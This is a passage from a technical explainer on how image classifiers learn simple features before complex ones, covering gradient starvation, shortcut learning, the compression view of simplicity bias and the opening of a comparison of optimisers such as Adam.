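Shuffling a photograph's pixels by a fixed rule removes no information, because anyone who knows the rule can undo it, but it makes a cat much harder to recognise. Fel and colleagues wanted a score that reflects this kind of difficulty, so they counted only the information that a linear probe can read. At each of $n$ layers, they fitted a probe that predicts the feature's value from the layer's activity. The probe's success is $R^2$, the share of the feature's variance that it explains. For a feature scaled to have a variance of 1, the complexity score is

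$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} R^2_\ell.$$

Here is an invented example with four layers:

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Whiskers | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both features are easy to read at the end, but much more of the network has to run before the whiskers are. (One sentence in the paper's main text has the direction backwards. The formula and the appendix agree that a score near 1 means complex.)

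### Sky early, whiskers late

Fel and colleagues had too many features to inspect one by one, so they grouped the 10,000 features into 150 clusters and looked at 30, from the simplest to the most complex. The simple clusters respond to sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and the text of watermarks. Clusters of medium complexity respond to trademarks, low-resolution images and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people in general. The most complex clusters respond to whiskers and insect legs, which are thin structures that a network has to follow across the image. Clusters for ears and curves also score high on complexity. The result for curves is a little surprising, because Kim and colleagues found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer. The two studies may not have found the same kind of feature, since Fel and colleagues studied only last-layer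 directions and named the clusters by eye.

Complex features were also more fragile. Adding random noise to an image changed their values more, and they were harder to recover when the researchers hid some of the layer's units.

Fel and colleagues measured when features appear by training linear probes at each epoch to predict the finished network's features from the last-layer activity. A feature that the probes could recover from the first epoch onwards got a low score, and one they could recover only near the end got a high score. The correlation between this timing score and complexity was close to 0.5. Complex features therefore tend to appear later, but there are many exceptions, because complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing. Some of the correlation may also come from using linear probes for both measures, since a feature that probes recover badly for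 any reason scores high on both.

The order also depends on which axes a researcher follows. In the conference abstract *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) tracked ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet along two sets of axes, the network's single units and its principal components. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much the activity varies along them from image to image. They computed these directions from the finished network and projected the activity from every epoch onto them. The components with the most variance were almost complete after one epoch, while some with little variance did not settle until the last epochs. Single units did not divide into early and late groups in this way.

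This fits the growth equation, in which stronger components grow faster, but the measurement could produce part of the order. Suppose the activity has 100 times as much variance along one axis as along another, and the early representation is the final one rotated by about 6 degrees in the plane of those two axes. The rotation then adds about as much variance from the high-variance axis to the low-variance axis as the low-variance axis has of its own. The low-variance axis looks half-formed and the high-variance axis looks finished, although both have rotated by the same angle. Chen and Bonner also conclude that principal components are the natural basis for studying visual features. That goes beyond what a comparison of two sets of axes can show, especially since the dictionary directions of Fel and colleagues, which belong to neither set, also show an order.

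### How a simple feature reaches the last layer

If early layers can already detect sky, something has to carry that signal to the class scores. ResNet-50 consists of blocks, and each block adds the result of its own computation to its input:

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell\big(f_\ell(x)\big).$$

The first term is the residual connection, which passes earlier activity on unchanged, and the second is the block's new computation. Fel and colleagues took the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features and measured how closely each feature's final value matched the activity on each path. From about the third block onwards, the residual connection carried nearly all the information for simple features. For complex features, the match improved gradually on both paths, so the network was still building them in later blocks. Fel and colleagues describe the simple features as "teleported"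 to the end and say they expected this result.

### Important features become readable earlier

The class scores are a linear function of the last layer, which makes a feature's contribution to a score easy to calculate: it is the amount of the feature present multiplied by a weight. Fel and colleagues defined importance as the average size of this contribution. At the end of the first epoch, importance had little to do with complexity. By epoch 90, the most important features were mostly simple. The complex ones still mattered as a group, because accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers removed them step by step. (Whether features learned early also hold back later ones is a separate question.)

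The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% at each epoch fell as training went on. Linear probes could decode these important features at earlier and earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling near the input, and suggest that the network develops shorter computations for the features it uses most.

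The curve could fall for other reasons. The researchers extracted a new set of features at every epoch, so the curve does not follow individual features through training, and it would also fall if features that had always been simple replaced complex ones in the top 1%. The score is also only accurate if each layer makes a feature as linearly readable as it can, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge is not true early in training. An early layer might contain a feature from the start in a form that a linear probe can't read. The score would then fall when the form changed, even if the network did not compute the feature in an earlier layer than before. All of these results come from one ResNet-50, so it isn't clear how much they would differ in another architecture or even with another random seed.

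### Averages first, then correlations

Fel and colleagues call a feature complex if the network they studied needs many layers to make it readable. Other research defines simplicity from the images alone. The simplest statistic of a class is its average image. The next simplest is the covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once and carry much of the information that makes an edge or an ear recognisable.

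The update rule for a single filter, which adds each patch $x$ in proportion to the error $y - p$, suggests why networks might learn these in order. While the score $s$ is still small,

$$p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4} - \tfrac{s^3}{48} + \dots$$

The first term alone gives the early movement along the difference between the class averages. The second term multiplies $s$, a weighted sum of pixels, by the pixels in $x$, which brings in products of two pixels and therefore covariances. The third brings in products of four pixels. Because $s$ starts small and grows, the terms become relevant one after another. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, worked out the equivalent expansion for a single unit trained on squared error.

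A two-pixel example shows what covariance adds. Suppose the first pixel is brighter by 1 on average in cat images than in other images, and the second has the same average in both. Within each class, the pixel values are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A filter that uses only the averages has weights (1, 0) and misclassifies 31% of images. A filter that also uses the covariance has weights (1, −0.8) and misclassifies 20%. The second pixel contains no information about cats by itself, but subtracting 0.8 times its value removes variation it shares with the first.

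The filter's score stays linear throughout training, so its function never becomes more complex in form. In the simulation by Refinetti and colleagues, where each of the two classes filled a rectangle, the weights first pointed along the difference between the class averages. They then turned towards the solution that uses covariance, and finally towards the best boundary, which depends on higher-order statistics.

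To test the idea on photographs, Refinetti and colleagues made "clones" of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest clone consists of random images that match only the average and covariance of each class. Two others come from image generators and capture progressively more of the higher-order statistics. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each clone and on the real photographs, using the same starting weights, and tested all four networks on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest clone was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs, so structure beyond averages and covariances made no difference to accuracy during that period. The networks trained on the other two clones matched its accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The same pattern appeared in other convolutional networks and vision transformers,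 and in networks already trained on ImageNet.

But equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks use the same information. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the test by training on real images and testing on altered ones. If a network uses only low-order statistics, it should classify a dog image as a goldfish once the image is given the low-order statistics of goldfish images. Removing all higher-order structure from the images also shouldn't reduce such a network's accuracy.

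For the first test, Belrose and colleagues adjusted each pixel so that its range of values across the dog images matched its range across the goldfish images. A Pekinese edited this way is still obviously a dog to a person, with slightly redder fur and darker grass. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, networks tended to assign the edited images to the class they had been adjusted to match, most often at around step 512. For the second test, the researchers generated images that match a class's averages and covariances but are otherwise as random as possible. The fake CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, yet partly trained networks classified them well. With more training, the networks did worse on the fakes and their loss rose again, because they had begun to use structure that the fakes lack.

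Belrose and colleagues offer a general argument for the order that doesn't depend on a particular network. For a single pixel with average $\mu$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \tfrac{1}{6}L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

The divisors 2, 6, 24 and so on make the higher-order terms small at the start of training. Training can increase the derivatives in those terms, but Belrose and colleagues expect the lower-order ones to grow first. They present this as motivation and do not claim to have proved it.

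### Wave strengths before wave positions

Any image is a sum of waves of different widths and orientations. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests. In textures whose statistics are the same everywhere, amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and phases contain the higher-order structure, including edges. An image with the amplitudes of a snake photograph and the phases of a bird photograph looks to people like a noisy bird.

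Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, used this division to test the order again. They trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then swapped the phases of the two classes in a copy of the test set. At first the network did about equally well on both test sets, so it must have been using amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped set than on the original, which means it had begun to use phases.

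They also proved how hard it is for a single unit to learn from phases alone. The unit has to tell pure noise from inputs with altered phases. If all directions in the input have equal variance, SGD needs somewhat more than $N^3$ examples, where $N$ is the number of pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, $N^3$ is about 17 million. The theorem describes how the number of examples grows with $N$ and doesn't predict an actual count, but growth this steep raises the question of how networks learn edges from photographs at all.

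The amplitudes of natural images seem to help networks learn from the phases. In photographs, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so broad waves are strong and fine ones are weak. When Ricci and colleagues trained networks on textures with every amplitude set to one, learning started much later. They then restored the natural fall-off but gave both classes the same amplitudes. The classes still differed only in their phases, but the network learned to separate them much sooner. They saw the same effect in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet images in ten broad classes. The strong waves concentrate the variance in a few directions, which SGD finds quickly, and useful phase information lies along some of them. Their calculation suggests that the required number of examples then grows only slightly faster than $N$. They call this a conjecture because one step of the argument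 is unproven.

### Why the first steps may be nearly linear

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had already reported that training begins by learning "an essentially linear classifier". That result is about the form of the learned function, while the claim about statistics is about which properties of the images determine it. The two are distinct, since the single filter described above is linear throughout training and still goes through every statistical stage.

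Narovlansky and Hanin (2026), in *Early learning in large residual networks*, derive that an idealised version of networks like ResNet starts by learning a linear function. In their calculation, the network's prediction for one image depends on how much that image overlaps with each training image. For random images with many pixels, these overlaps are tiny. The linear part of the prediction contains each overlap once, while a quadratic part contains it twice and is therefore smaller by a factor of about $N$. As $N$ goes to infinity, only the linear part is left. At the order they calculate, the output after two steps of gradient descent is the same as that of a network whose features never change, and the first difference appears at step three.

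The result rests on strong assumptions. The width and depth of the network go to infinity first, followed by the number of training images and then the number of pixels. The blocks have no hidden layers, the inputs are Gaussian noise, and every step uses the whole training set. The explicit formulas cover only three steps, and Narovlansky and Hanin conjecture that the same structure holds at later steps. They checked this in simulations by measuring $|f(2x) + f(0) - 2f(x)|$, which is zero for any linear function plus a constant. This quantity fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$, though they call the result only suggestive. Blocks with one hidden layer behaved similarly.

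Unlike Gaussian noise, photographs have their variance concentrated in a few directions, so two photographs overlap much more than two noise images with the same number of pixels. The nonlinear terms are therefore probably less suppressed in real training than in the theory. Narovlansky and Hanin take the result partly as a warning that a limit in which networks learn only linear functions early on may be a poor model of feature learning.

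### Is the order due to the learner or the data?

In *Position*, which urges AI researchers to study training as a process, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise an objection to the idea of a simplicity bias. Gradient descent may just learn the most common patterns in the training data first. If simple patterns are more common, whether because of nature or the way people collect photographs, the result would look like a preference for simplicity.

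The objection is hard to dismiss for the features that Fel and colleagues studied. Sky and grass appear in photographs from many classes, whereas whiskers and insect legs belong to a few, so frequency and complexity are confounded in ImageNet. Frequency also affects their importance measure, because a feature that appears in more images contributes more on average, even if its weight is the same. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the sediment effect.

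To separate the two explanations, researchers need images in which they control frequency and complexity independently. They could add a simple cue, such as a colour tint, and a complex one, such as a thin curved line that has to be traced, to otherwise random images. When present, the two cues should predict the label equally reliably and alter the pixels equally strongly. The researchers then vary how many images contain each cue and record when the network learns it.

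| Images with the tint | Images with the line | Prediction if only frequency matters | Prediction if only complexity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Tint first | Tint first |
| 50% | 50% | Both at the same time | Tint first |
| 10% | 90% | Line first | Tint first |

Ordinary photographs resemble the first row, where the two explanations make the same prediction. If both factors matter, the experiment can also show how much more common the line must be before the network learns it as early as the tint. Fel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann that uses controlled datasets of this general kind.

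In the noise model of Ricci and colleagues, learning to detect the altered phases takes more than $N^3$ examples when all directions have equal variance, while earlier theory puts the number for a signal in pairwise correlations at roughly $N$. Rarity can't explain this gap, because every input of the structured class contains the altered phases. Changing the learner can also remove an order without changing the data. For example, the simplified version of Muon learns all components of a linear network at the same speed.

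The data matter too. In the cotton and lace experiment, changing only the shape of the amplitude spectrum, with the same network and labels, changed how soon the network learned the phases. The set of classes may also have an effect. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, followed a ResNet-50 as it learned handwritten digits. It separated 7 from 2 and 6 early, using strokes that 2 and 6 mostly lack, and separated 7 from 1 and 9 only later, because they share several strokes with it. The experiment is small and correlational, but it suggests that when a stroke becomes useful depends partly on which other digits the network has to tell apart.

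## Why does a network rely on some predictive features and ignore others?

The term "simplicity bias" often covers two claims. The first is that training picks up simple features before complex ones. The second is that the finished network relies on simple features even when complex ones also predict the label. The learning curves of linear networks and ResNet-50 support the first claim, with many exceptions, but a network doesn't necessarily keep favouring the features it learned first. One that learns to detect sky in its first epoch and whiskers much later could still end up using both. When a network does keep favouring early features, it may depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, like graffiti on freight cars.

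### How one feature starves another

The update rule gives a reason to expect the second kind of bias, because it multiplies every weight's change by the prediction error $y - p$. Once one feature has made the predictions correct, the error is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would have strengthened the other features.

Suppose every image contains two cues that both identify the class perfectly. The strong cue has the value +3 in "yes" images and −3 in "no" images, and the weak cue has the values +1 and −1. A single filter adds them up with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which start at zero. Let $z_1 = 3w_1$ and $z_2 = w_2$ be the amounts by which each cue pushes the score towards the correct class, and let $m = z_1 + z_2$. The size of the error is then $1/(1+e^m)$ for every image, and gradient descent gives

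$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = \frac{9}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^m}.$$

The strong cue's 9 is 3 times 3, because the cue's size affects both the weight update and the score. Adding the two equations and solving gives $m + e^m = 1 + 10t$, and the weak cue supplies a tenth of $m$. Without the strong cue, $m$ would follow $m + e^m = 1 + t$, and the weak cue would supply all of it.

| Time | Error left, both cues present | Weak cue's contribution, both present | Weak cue's contribution, trained alone |
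|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

At time 100, the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%. The weak cue's contribution to the score would give only 67% by itself, although a network trained on that cue alone would have reached 99%. That contribution keeps growing, so this one-layer model never completely ignores the weak cue.

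A second layer makes the imbalance much larger. Let each cue have one weight in each layer, as in the earlier linear network, and let both contributions start at 0.001. Each now grows in proportion to its own size as well as the error:

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = \frac{6\,z_1}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = \frac{2\,z_2}{1+e^m}.$$

Both equations contain the same error, so whenever the strong cue's contribution grows by some factor, the weak cue's contribution grows by the cube root of that factor. When the strong contribution reaches 4.6, which is enough for 99% confidence, it has grown 4,600-fold, while the weak one has grown only about 17-fold, to 0.017. In the one-layer model, the weak contribution would have reached 0.5 by the same point.

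*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the name "gradient starvation" for an effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features that differ in strength in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). By their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the features are slightly coupled and a network in the lazy training regime learns to separate two classes with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their features are uncorrelated directions computed from the network's gradients, so they need not match anything a person would name.

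The usual classification loss, $-\ln p_y$, links components through the shared error, so a strong one can slow a weak one. This did not happen in the linear network with squared error, because squared error lets uncorrelated components learn independently.

Pezeshki and colleagues also show the effect in a ReLU network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. A slight shift of the points opens a narrow straight gap between the classes. The network then uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the training points. Longer training, weight decay and several other standard changes did not restore the curved boundary.

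### A digit above a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how extreme the bias can get in image classifiers. They placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In the first class, the digit was always 0 and the photograph always showed a car, while in the second, the digit was always 1 and the photograph always showed a truck. A network could therefore use either half of the image, or both, to tell the classes apart.

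Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy after training on 50,000 images in which one half was a photograph, the other half was a digit, and both matched the label. To measure how much the networks relied on each half, the researchers shuffled either the photographs or the digits among the test images so that they no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the photographs left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits scrambled them. The networks were capable of learning from the photographs, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% when trained on photographs alone.

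*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work used semi-synthetic data, such as stitched images, because the field had no rigorous general definition of a feature. For their artificial data, Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A feature is simple if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands along a line, so that the boundary needs several thresholds.

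Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one single-threshold feature and 249 banded ones, all perfectly predictive, and the networks used only the simple one. When it was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues also prove a result for a network with one hidden layer and a feature with three bands, where one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. After training, the network has much larger weights for the simple feature than for the banded one, whose weights stay near their random starting values.

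As with the disk and the ring, the two classes have the same average on a three-band feature, so the weight updates from that feature cancel, while those from the simple feature add up. Hidden units could eventually learn to separate the bands, but the simple feature removes the error first.

In another experiment, the simple feature was noisy and predicted only 95% of the labels, while each banded feature predicted 100%. The networks still used only the noisy feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not improve it. This is stronger evidence of a harmful bias than the digit experiment, where using the digit is a perfectly good way to predict the training labels.

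### Is the photograph really ignored?

In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the digit-and-photograph task with a small network of four fully connected layers. One test replaced the digit in each image with the other class's digit but kept the label, and another did the same with the photograph. After ordinary training, swapping digits made nearly all answers wrong, while swapping photographs had no effect. The network therefore relied on the digit and not the photograph, as in the original experiment.

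Yunis then tested whether the network's middle layers contained information about the photograph. A linear probe given the activity of all these layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some information about the photograph therefore reaches the middle layers without affecting the answer, as in the earlier case where probes could read a count that the network didn't use.

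The probe behind that figure combined the activity of five networks from the early rounds of a special training procedure, in which only the first round is ordinary training. Yunis also warns that the absolute accuracies are probably high because the probe was large. Without the same probe on untrained networks as a baseline, 65.1% does not show that training built a car detector. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), which used a ten-class version of the task, even suggests that an extreme simplicity bias may make a network lose some of the random features it started with.

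In the thesis's special procedure, Yunis identified the three strongest directions in each layer's weights after each round of training, then reset the network and retrained it while blocking updates along all the directions identified so far. In the first round, the top two directions of the first layer were detectors for the digits. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors in more than 60% of images, so the network had come to depend on the photographs. The probe's accuracy rose to 69.3%, although the reported uncertainty of 3.9 points is nearly as large as the increase.

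This result supports the starvation account, because blocking the dominant directions let the network learn from the photographs without any new data. (Changing the optimiser to Muon did not have this effect.) But validation error also rose from round to round, and the procedure hardly helped in larger image classifiers. A combination of networks trained this way scored 30.4% on a transfer test, against 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starts.

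### What an untrained network makes available

To predict which feature a network will rely on, a researcher needs a measure of how easily each feature can be read from the network that doesn't depend on the outcome of training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) took this measure from untrained networks. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, at random positions and angles, and fitted linear probes to the upper layers of ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network. The probes identified colour perfectly in both networks, followed by shape and then texture. In a second set of images, where many small letters form one large letter, probes on untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

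The researchers then trained the networks to classify one feature while the others varied independently of the label. Training strengthened the relevant feature unless it was already at the maximum. It weakened the irrelevant features, but they could still be read out with above-chance accuracy.

Next, they made two features equally good predictors. When colour and shape both determined the label, colour became almost perfectly readable and shape lagged far behind. When shape and texture did, shape came out ahead. In some layers the losing feature was harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The order of preference matched the order in the untrained networks. Three features make a short ranking that could match by luck, but it held in both architectures. (It says little about texture and shape in ImageNet models, which see very different images.)

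They also varied how well a second feature predicted the label while the first remained perfect. They expected training to preserve the second feature better as the two became more correlated, but training made it harder to read by roughly the same amount until the correlation was very high. At the highest setting they tested, where the second feature matched the first in at least 90% of images, training made it slightly easier to read than before.

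The clearest test used strings of 32 bits instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature that depends on how bits combine, so no single bit predicts the label. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout the test. The network relied on it when the easy feature was nearly useless. But when the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was still the better predictor.

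Probes could read the easy feature even when it was useless. They could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The individual bits of the hard feature were still about 80% readable, so the network had kept the bits without computing their combination.

### Predictivity and availability

These results depend on two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability, which later research on shortcuts treats separately. Predictivity is how well someone could guess the label from the feature alone. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature. Hermann and Lampinen use how readable a feature is in an untrained network as a guide to its availability. A faint watermark on every photograph of one class might be highly predictive but barely available. Background colour might be only moderately predictive but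 available from the first training step.

The single filter shows how the two interact. Let one cue match the label in 80% of images and have size 2, while another matches in 90% and has size 1, with the errors of the two cues independent. At the first step, each cue's influence on the score grows in proportion to its size squared times its accuracy above chance:

$$2^2 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 1.2, \qquad 1^2 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.4.$$

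The less predictive cue starts with three times the influence of the more predictive one. With unlimited training and data, however, each cue's contribution settles at the log-odds of that cue being right, which is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for the less predictive cue and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for the more predictive one. The filter then follows the more predictive cue whenever the two disagree.

In this model, availability affects only timing, so the first kind of simplicity bias occurs without the second. In the experiment with strings, the bias lasted until the end of training. The hard feature required several layers to work together, and the network had only 256 training examples, few enough that it might fit the exceptions to the easy feature one by one. The finished network's bias may therefore depend on the amount of training data.

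### When more data changes the feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn that dependence into a prediction. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the corrections it needs. The total length of the message in bits is

$$\text{total} = L(\text{rule}) + N \times (\text{average bits per label}),$$

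where a label to which the rule gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A simple rule is cheap to describe, but its errors cost something for every image. A complex rule has a high fixed cost that more data can repay. The theory treats a trained network as if it had picked the rule with the shortest total message.

Suppose a colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, leaving 0.469 bits per label to encode. A shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time, leaving 0.081 bits per label. A third rule, which also recognises faint watermarks that show which camera took the picture, takes 10,000 bits and is right 99.9% of the time, leaving 0.011 bits per label.

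| Training images | Colour rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **519** | 1,081 | 10,011 |
| 10,000 | 4,740 | **1,808** | 10,114 |
| 1,000,000 | 469,000 | 81,800 | **21,400** |

The shape rule takes 950 more bits to describe than the colour rule but saves 0.388 bits per label, so it becomes the better choice at about 2,450 images. The watermark rule becomes better than the shape rule at about 130,000 images. If colour were right only 80% of the time, the shape rule would become the better choice at about 1,480 images.

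The middle row matters most for robustness because the network learns the shape rule there, and only that rule still works if the colours and cameras change after training. The network relies on the colour shortcut when it has too little data, and too much data can make a complicated shortcut worth learning.

Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks at the edge of the image. The task was to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5. They trained new networks on different amounts of data and measured reliance by shuffling one feature at a time. As predicted, reliance moved from colour to digit shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all settings. The main mismatch was that real networks switched gradually, using a mixture of features near the predicted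 point.

The high correlation is impressive, but the theory relies partly on measurements of the networks it describes. To estimate how many bits a rule takes, the researchers train networks on data where only that feature predicts the label, and add up the excess loss until the networks have learned it. A simple rule is therefore one that a network learns from few examples. This predicts which feature a network will rely on when several are available, but it does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The theory also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, whereas most photographs contain many partial cues that overlap.

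Compression and gradient starvation are fairly compatible explanations. A perfect shortcut, as in the digits and photographs, leaves no error to learn from, and no amount of similar data makes another feature worth the added complexity. If the shortcut is wrong for some images, those images keep producing large gradients. A network can memorise a handful of exceptions, but as they accumulate, learning the feature that explains them all becomes simpler than memorising them. The noisy simple feature of Shah and colleagues is harder to explain, because their networks did not switch even with enough data to learn the better features alone. This is consistent with the compression theory only if the number of examples was still below the switching point.

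### Coarse colour and fine texture

Most of these experiments used artificial combinations of features. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, looked for the same problem in real images in which fine texture should matter more than overall shape, such as images of tissue under a microscope, fabrics and types of ground. They removed the lowest spatial frequencies, which describe gradual shading, from both the training and test images and retrained the networks.

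Removing some information from the images improved accuracy by up to 10%. In the ground collection, which has 40 classes, ResNet-50 averaged 69.0% across six training recipes with SGD. Removing only the broadest component, which is the average colour of the whole image, raised the average to 76.0%. With Adam, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 76.1%, and all twelve recipes improved. These networks therefore classified gravel and grass better without information about how bright or how green the picture was overall.

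The researchers also measured how much ordinary networks depended on each component by removing it only from the test images. By this measure, average colour accounted for 28% in the ground collection, far more than any fine component. The figure was 47% when the images were shrunk to 56 by 56 pixels. This test is less convincing than retraining, because removing the average shifts every pixel and produces images unlike any the network has seen. The gain from retraining fits the account of Şirin and colleagues, in which easy broad features crowd out better fine ones, but removing the average also evens out differences in lighting, which could help even a network that had no shortcut.

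Reliance on broad components made the networks fragile. Artificial fog, which mainly changes those components, reduced accuracy by as much as 70%. Networks trained without them did up to 40% better in fog. Blur, which removes fine detail, did little damage to the ordinary networks.

Removing broad waves improved accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of network and texture collection. The two exceptions were vision transformers trained on fabrics. On CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Pretraining helped some models. DINOv3, with 840 million parameters, did not gain from the removal, while the smaller DINOv2 still gained up to 1.5%. CLIP lost accuracy sharply when the broad waves were removed, so it depended on them and could not replace them.

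Broad waves are strong, which helped the networks of Ricci and colleagues learn from wave positions sooner. This strength also makes broad waves highly available, and here it seems to have led the networks to rely more on lighting and background.

### When the bias helps and when it harms

A bias towards simple features is useful when those features will still predict the label later. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that in that case starvation prevents overfitting, because the network stops learning before it picks up weak patterns that occur in the training images by chance. The bias also protected the network in the watermark experiment of Marty and colleagues, where a network trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit itself instead of the more complex rule.

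The harm is clearest when the shortcut fails for a group that is rare in training. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, so signs that the person was a woman predicted blond hair well. The network classified 94.6% of images correctly overall, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group.

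Depending on one feature also makes a network easier to fool. Shah and colleagues found a single small pattern that made one of their networks fail when added to any of the stacked images. Nearly all of the pattern was in the digit, and the photograph stayed intact. The problem can't be detected from the network's confidence, because if a network doesn't use the photograph, its confidence is just as high when the photograph contradicts the digit.

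One remedy is to stop the strong feature from driving the scores so high. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on large scores, which in their theory removes the coupling between features. With a variant of this penalty, accuracy for the worst group rose to 83.2% while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. In the two-cue calculation, however, the penalty doesn't correct the imbalance if both cues are perfect in every image, because it shrinks their contributions in the same proportion. Yunis likewise notes that the method needs data in which no single simple feature is perfectly predictive.

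Pezeshki and colleagues also tried the penalty on coloured digits. During training, colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, while the digit's shape could predict it at most 75% of the time because some labels were deliberately wrong. In the test images, colour usually indicated the wrong label. An ordinary network scored 23.7%, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The network trained with the penalty still used colour, since it was wrong as often as the ordinary one on coloured images without a digit. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour.

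In the training images, though, colour was a better predictor than shape, and nothing in the training data indicated that using it was a mistake. The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty on the test images, where colour was misleading, and did the same for the methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that this isn't possible in general. Knowing that shape would remain predictive and colour would not required information from outside the training set.

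## Does the choice of optimiser change what a network learns?

Networks learn strong cues at the expense of weak ones partly because plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and strong cues produce larger gradients. An optimiser that evens out step sizes might therefore help the network learn more from weak cues. Adam and Muon both even out step sizes, in different ways.

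### Three rules for using a gradient

With SGD, a weight whose gradient is 100 times larger moves 100 times as far. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + (1-\beta_1)(g - m), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v + (1-\beta_2)(g^2 - v).$$

Each average moves a small part of the way towards its latest value. Adam then divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the step:

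$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

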